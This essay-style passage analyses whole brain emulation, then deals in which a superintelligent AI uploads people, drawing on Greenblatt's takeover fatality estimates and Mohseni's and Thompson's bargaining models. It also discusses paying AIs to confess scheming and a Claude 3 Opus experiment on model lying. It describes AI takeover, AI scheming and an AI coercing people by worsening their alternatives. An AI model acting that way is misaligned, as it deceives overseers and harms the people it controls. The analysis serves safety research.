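Eckersley and Sandberg think openness would make emulation technology safer if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, but may make it more dangerous if computer insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They find some reason to expect that the computers can be kept secure, and tentatively recommend open science and open source software.

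*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that an upload today would need 10,000 to 40,000 processors. According to a summary of the same post, it would run at most about five times as fast as a brain. By Eckersley and Sandberg's argument for early arrival, now would therefore be a fairly safe time for uploads to arrive. But uploading is probably decades away, and processors will keep getting cheaper, so uploads could arrive much more abruptly than they would today.

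*Cyber Apocalypse Now*, a 2026 ChinaTalk interview with Joshua Saxe, a former AI security lead at Meta, discusses why the "cyber Pearl Harbor" predicted since the early 2000s never arrived. It also covers why AI has so far favoured defenders, partly by fixing bugs in bulk, and whether swarms of hacking agents will change that. The interview describes even frontier AI labs, which have very valuable software to protect, as having the security culture of a "grad student lab". An uploading company in a hurry might be no better. A careful owner can probably defend processor time against most outsiders today, but nobody can reliably protect a program from the owner of the machine it runs on.

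I would expect openness to help more than it hurts for the emulator itself. 

A company that hosts uploads would have the code anyway, so keeping it secret would mostly stop guardians and independent experts from seeing it. The AMD case supports this. AMD disclosed one of the flaws in 2021 with few details, and outsiders learned how serious it was only when Shen and Qin worked out how to exploit it in 2026. They also published working attack code, which helps attackers as well as defenders. The argument for openness doesn't apply to scan files, and it's weaker for research that could help people build dangerous AI.

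### Uploads as a danger to other people

Dictators need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. An upload with enough hardware could fill those posts with copies of itself. Bostrom and Shulman note that a group of minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared goal would be hard to deter by punishing individuals, and could spread across several countries to survive action by any one government.

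*Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) pays a lot of attention to who should be uploaded first. It imagines many copies of one person working on the same problem, much faster than a human and with perfect recall. It argues that if no other controls exist, the first upload's most important task would be to develop safeguards for humanity. Whoever chose that person would therefore have great influence.

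Hardware would limit the danger at first. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that 1% of the world's AI computing power in 2026 could run about 20 uploads at normal speed. Twenty brilliant people who never slept would be useful but unlikely to take over the world, especially since the same processors could run far more AI agents. The danger would grow as hardware got cheaper.

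The research could also be dangerous before anyone completes an upload. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on LessWrong and the EA Forum, accepts that a true human emulation would be very helpful, but argues that trying to build one does more harm than good:

1. Researchers can't go straight from nothing to a whole emulation. They will first learn to emulate parts of the brain, or some of the ways it learns.
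2. Some of these partial emulations would capture what makes human brains powerful without capturing what makes people humane.
3. AI developers would use them to build more capable AI, which the author expects to be catastrophic.
4. A project that solves between 5% and 95% of the problem is therefore harmful, and most projects that make progress will end up in that range.

The author doubts that a secret project could avoid this, because it would be too large and too long to keep secret. Copying a brain without understanding it wouldn't help much either, since the same tools could copy a useful piece of cortex. Using machine learning to fill gaps in the model could make things worse, because the result might behave like a human for 30 seconds and then gradually become something alien.

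A commenter who works on AI alignment agrees with the main argument but defends mapping connectomes. The commenter says such maps could help explain how innate drives produce compassion, which would help make AI kind but isn't needed to make it capable. The author replies that people have often justified speeding up AI a little for the sake of safety, with bad results. They differ mainly over how much acceleration to accept for progress on alignment.

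Emulation research may speed up AI only slightly. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that spending $100 million on it would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. That figure is only a rough guide, because it comes from an appendix written mostly by an AI model. But AI has advanced very quickly without anything close to a brain emulation, and emulation research would have to produce a major discovery to change its pace. The net-harm argument looks weaker now than it would have when AI was further from human abilities.

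The opposing case is that uploads would carry human values. People understand each other's motives far better than those of a new kind of AI, and a faithful upload of a decent person should start out decent. Even the net-harm post says a true human emulation would be mostly aligned with human values. Early uploads would also be too large to spread quickly through other people's computers.

Decent people have always lived with limits. They get tired, need other people's cooperation, and eventually die. Nobody knows how well someone's values would last without those limits. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom notes that uploads might inherit people's darker motives or behave abnormally in an unfamiliar environment. In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell rejects creating a superintelligence from a brain emulation as "so obviously a bad idea".

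An upload's values are also only as secure as the machine it runs on. Clause 4 would let a host edit a kind person to be ruthless and then copy the edited version, and a thief with the scan file could do the same.

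## When the other party to the deal is an AI

The host in the example contract is a company, so a court, a competitor or an angry family can put pressure on it. Suppose instead that the host is an AI far more capable than any human organization. It offers to upload people and run them in return for their land and energy, or for their cooperation while it builds.

Such a deal is speculative, since no such AI exists. The offer comes up mostly in passing, in online debates about what would happen to humans if an AI took over. Economists, philosophers and legal scholars have written more about whether any bargain with such an AI would be kept.

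### Whether an unwanted upload counts as a death

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research started one of these debates in 2025 with *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. Greenblatt guesses that about half of all living people would die if AIs with goals their developers never intended seized power.

That guess depends on how you count uploads. Greenblatt counts an upload as a death only if the person didn't consent and wouldn't be fine with it on reflection, for example because they hate what happens to them afterwards. Greenblatt's definition of a takeover also excludes an AI that gains power by paying humans and largely keeping its side of the deals. So if one AI owned the Earth and everyone lived on its machines, that could be a catastrophe or the result of many honest sales.

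Greenblatt doesn't expect forced uploading to be common, because keeping people physically alive would take a powerful AI only slightly more resources than uploading them. Either way, the AI would lose resources mainly by slowing its expansion while it moves people into shelters or scans them, because some distant galaxies drift out of reach during the delay. Greenblatt guesses that sparing the whole Earth would take less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually use, and keeping people only as uploads perhaps a trillionth.

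The second figure looks too low. If a year's delay loses about a billionth, a trillionth allows about nine hours, which is little time to find and scan eight billion people. In the comments, Greenblatt says that the delays for shelters and for scanning seem comparable, and that the loss from giving people an entire star later would be negligible next to the loss from either delay.

One commenter doubted that the resources required were so similar. An AI could store the scan files without running them, and start them only if it met someone who wanted to trade for them, such as aliens who care about humans. Stored files would also appeal to more kinds of buyer than a living planet would. The people being sold would have no say in the trade. Greenblatt agreed that uploads nobody ever restarts are dead, but thought running some would take so few resources that an AI with any motive to run them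 would do so.

The deeper disagreement is about whether a tiny share of the AI's resources is a small thing for it to give up. A billionth of everything the AI could reach might be a galaxy. Another commenter pointed out that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents just buys peaches, rather than spending 1% of their money on apples. Greenblatt replied that there is also a kind of caring that makes you give up a small fraction of what you have, however rich you are, and that most people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. Greenblatt later estimated about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough to use even a ten-billionth of their resources to keep humans alive. Nobody has good evidence about this, because it depends on the motives of minds that don't exist yet.

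### Three options and who arranged them

The commenter who doubted the costs also raised a harder problem about consent. An AI might manoeuvre people into choosing between dying, living physically at a modest standard, and uploading to live perhaps a thousand times better. The commenter expected most people to choose uploading on reflection, but called this "pretty ambiguous consent at best". Greenblatt agreed that such cases are messy, but didn't think they made much difference to the estimates.

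| Option | What the person gets | What they still control | Can they switch later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| Modest physical life | A shelter, with food and air from the AI | Their body and their work | Yes, if the offer stays open |
| Rich uploaded life | Great comfort and a very long life, if the upload is conscious and is them | Nothing that the AI can't copy, edit or switch off | Not back to a body, after a destructive scan |

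The modest physical life is the only option that keeps the others available, so someone unsure about uploading has a good reason to start there. An AI that set a short deadline would remove that reason. Another commenter expected many religious people to find uploading more frightening than death.

Agar's wager helps to show what the AI gains by making the alternative to uploading worse. Uploading is the better bet only if $pU > L$, where $p$ is the chance of surviving the upload, $U$ is the value of the uploaded life, and $L$ is the value of the life a person would otherwise have. Suppose $p$ is 0.5 and $U$ is 60, so uploading has an expected value of 30. Someone whose ordinary life on a healthy Earth is worth 100 should refuse. If the AI ruins the Earth and leaves only life in shelters, worth 20, the same person should accept the same upload. To persuade them without ruining the Earth,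 the AI would have had to offer an uploaded life worth more than 200.

So people's acceptance is weak evidence that the offer is good. It matters more who set $L$. An AI that offers to upload people because an asteroid is about to destroy the Earth is rescuing them, but an AI whose own factories are boiling the oceans is making them choose between harms that it caused.

The case is less clear when the AI acts through markets. It might buy farmland and power stations from willing sellers until food costs more than most people earn. It would not have threatened anyone who refuses to upload, but it would have made their alternatives much worse.

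*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) distinguishes two baselines that are easy to confuse, what humans had before the AI and what they would get if bargaining failed. Bargaining guarantees people only the second, which can be much lower. A peaceful deal that both sides accept can therefore leave people worse off than if the AI had never existed.

A reasonable first test of an uploading offer is the pre-AI baseline, which asks whether people end up better off than they would have been without the AI. The asteroid rescue passes because the AI didn't cause the asteroid. The offer made as the oceans boil fails, and so does the market offer for anyone who had nothing to sell. A deal can pass this test and still be unfair, as when an AI gains a galaxy and people get only slightly better lives.

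### Why an AI would pay for what it could take

In Mohseni's model, humans stay as well off as before only if they have leverage over the AI or the AI cares about them. They have leverage if the AI depends on what they supply, or if they can make it worse off if bargaining breaks down.

Suppose the AI makes resources $s$ times as productive in human hands. People then need a share $1/s$ of all resources to live as well as they did before. Let $\theta$ be the fraction of its full productivity that the AI would keep without human help, and $\bar{x}$ the share that keeps human workers and institutions going. If the AI cares nothing for people, a bargain can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only if

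$$\theta < 1 - \max(\bar{x},\, 1/s).$$

If $s$ is 4 and $\bar{x}$ is less than a quarter, such a bargain is possible until the AI can keep three quarters of its productivity without people. Once the AI doesn't need people at all, a bargain is possible only if they can destroy more than a quarter of its potential output. Mohseni assumes that both kinds of leverage shrink as AI becomes more capable, which seems likely but isn't a result of the model.

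Without leverage, people depend on the AI's care. Let $\alpha$ be the weight the AI puts on human welfare, from 0 to 1, and $\kappa$ what it could produce for its own goals with all the resources. If the AI needs nothing from people and has all the bargaining power, the payoffs in Mohseni's model imply that it gives them the share $1/s$ only if

$$\alpha \ge \frac{\kappa}{\kappa + s/e}, \qquad e \approx 2.718.$$

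With $s = 4$, $\alpha$ has to be at least 0.986 when $\kappa = 100$ and at least 0.9998 when $\kappa = 10{,}000$. These numbers depend on the units, but Mohseni shows that the requirement approaches perfect alignment if the AI's appetite for resources has no limit.

This seems to contradict Greenblatt's view that a tiny amount of care could be enough. The two differ partly because Greenblatt asks only whether people survive, and imagines an AI that gives up a fixed fraction of whatever it owns. Uploading would also bring the two views closer. If uploads could live as well as people do now on a millionth of the resources, $s$ would be a million, and $\alpha$ would need to be only about 0.03 even with $\kappa = 10{,}000$.

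An AI that cared slightly about people would have a sensible reason to offer them uploading, and if it cared about what they wanted, it would also have reason to ask first. But it would save resources whenever someone accepted, which gives it an incentive to make the alternatives look bad.

### Whether it would keep its promise

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that humans should let AIs make contracts, own property and sue. Without these rights, each side has a reason to disable the other first. An AI that had them could sell people a cancer cure in exchange for computing power, and both sides would lose future trades if they fought. The AI would also have property that a court could take away. But Salib and Goldstein exclude the most capable AIs from their argument because, in a passage that Mohseni quotes, such AIs "may simply not need anything from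 humans". The AI in the uploading scenario is probably one of these, or becomes one once people have given up their land and moved onto its machines.

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is more optimistic about these hard cases. Thompson imagines a superintelligence that puts no weight on human welfare and wants zinc that humans own. If governments can punish theft at a reasonable cost, the superintelligence buys the zinc. If governments can't, but people can flee to a rival AI, the superintelligence takes only some of the zinc so that people stay.

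If people have nowhere to go, a patient AI taxes them instead of taking everything, because people who lose everything stop producing much. Let $S$ be what it gains by taking everything once, $T$ what it gets from a tax in each period, and $r$ what it can take in each later period from people it has already robbed. If it values the next period at a fraction $\delta$ of this one, it prefers the tax when

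$$\delta(S - r) \ge S - T.$$

With $S = 100$, $T = 30$ and $r = 5$, $\delta$ must be at least 0.74. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough to meet this threshold, since it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan.

In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI gets only one chance to steal from people. They respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to take. An AI that wants more has to pay in advance and wait for the goods, so it is trading on credit. It does this if it is patient enough to value the later goods more than ignoring people and using its time elsewhere. If the goods are worth 10 to it on delivery and ignoring people is worth 8, it pays in advance as long as the wait reduces the value of the goods by no more than 20%.

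These arguments all assume that people can withhold something. Uploading gives most of it to the host.

| What restrains the AI | What this requires | What happens once people are uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Humans can hurt the AI at a price worth paying | People on its machines can't, so somebody outside has to |
| Exit | People take their work with them when they leave | The old host can keep a copy that goes on working |
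| Taxing instead of stealing | People produce less after losing everything | The host can restore or edit a discouraged worker |
| Trading on credit | People can refuse to produce | The host can restart a worker until one agrees |
| Repeated contracts | Both sides want future trades | The host already has what it would have bought |

In the tax example, if the AI can restore its workers from a saved state every morning, robbing them barely reduces what they produce. If $r$ rises from 5 to 95, the AI would need a $\delta$ of at least 14, but $\delta$ can't exceed 1. Thompson also argues that even a superintelligence that enslaved people would feed and educate them, because cruelty reduces output. That argument offers some protection to a biological worker but much less to an upload whose host can go back to a file from before the cruelty.

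An uploading deal also reverses the order of exchange in Thompson's model, where the AI pays first and people deliver later. People give up their land and bodies at the start, and the AI provides hosting in return over centuries, so they are lenders with no way to enforce repayment. The deal itself also shifts power to the AI. Mohseni draws on a related idea from research on war, that a party whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger.

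People could improve their position by asking the AI to deliver computers first, to humans who would own and run them, and then uploading a few thousand volunteers at a time. Those who still had bodies would control something the AI wanted, and could stop uploading if it treated the volunteers badly. This would give the AI a reason to behave well, but the reason would weaken with every group that uploaded and disappear when nobody was left to persuade. Those still waiting would also need accurate information about how the volunteers were being treated, which would be hard to get if the AI controlled the computers or could break into them.

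People would also have to hold out together. Thompson treats humanity as a single player, but an AI could bargain with eight billion people separately. It might offer the first million twice as much as everyone after them. Each person would then have a reason to hurry, even if they would all do better by waiting.

### When people pay the AI

Some AI safety researchers propose deals in which humans, as the stronger party, would offer an AI money or compute for admitting that it had been scheming or for reporting other copies of itself. Salib told *Transformer* that an AI that can't get what it wants by cooperating has only uncooperative options left.

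The AI in these deals is in a similar position to an upload. It runs on its developer's machines, and the developer can copy it, retrain it, or put it in a fake situation to see what it does. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research expects AIs to be wary of offers because developers have a strong incentive to trick them into revealing misalignment. It is unclear whether a developer's promise to one running copy also covers the others, or whether one copy's promise binds the rest.

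Greenblatt and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, tested a small deal with Claude 3 Opus, one of the company's older models. They let the model object to tasks it didn't want to do, in some cases offering to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose, and looked at whether this stopped it from lying to them. The model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid the $4,000. But offering money had no more effect than letting the model take its objections directly to Fish.

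The model had no way to make the researchers pay, but they had their own reason to, because later models are more likely to believe an offer if people have kept earlier ones. Lukas Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton want companies to make keeping such offers a formal policy. Companies would mark genuine offers with a credible "honest" tag and compensate an AI if they had deceived it in a safety test. An honest policy could still create bad incentives. If a company pays $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, an AI could scheme, keep the evidence and sell it. An AI that confesses can also lose from the deal even if it gets paid, because its developer may retrain it or never release it.

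These AIs have information to sell, which an upload might not. Their developers own the hardware but still can't reliably tell what a model is hiding. A superintelligence hosting a human mind could question as many copies as it liked, and might be able to read the answers directly from the file.
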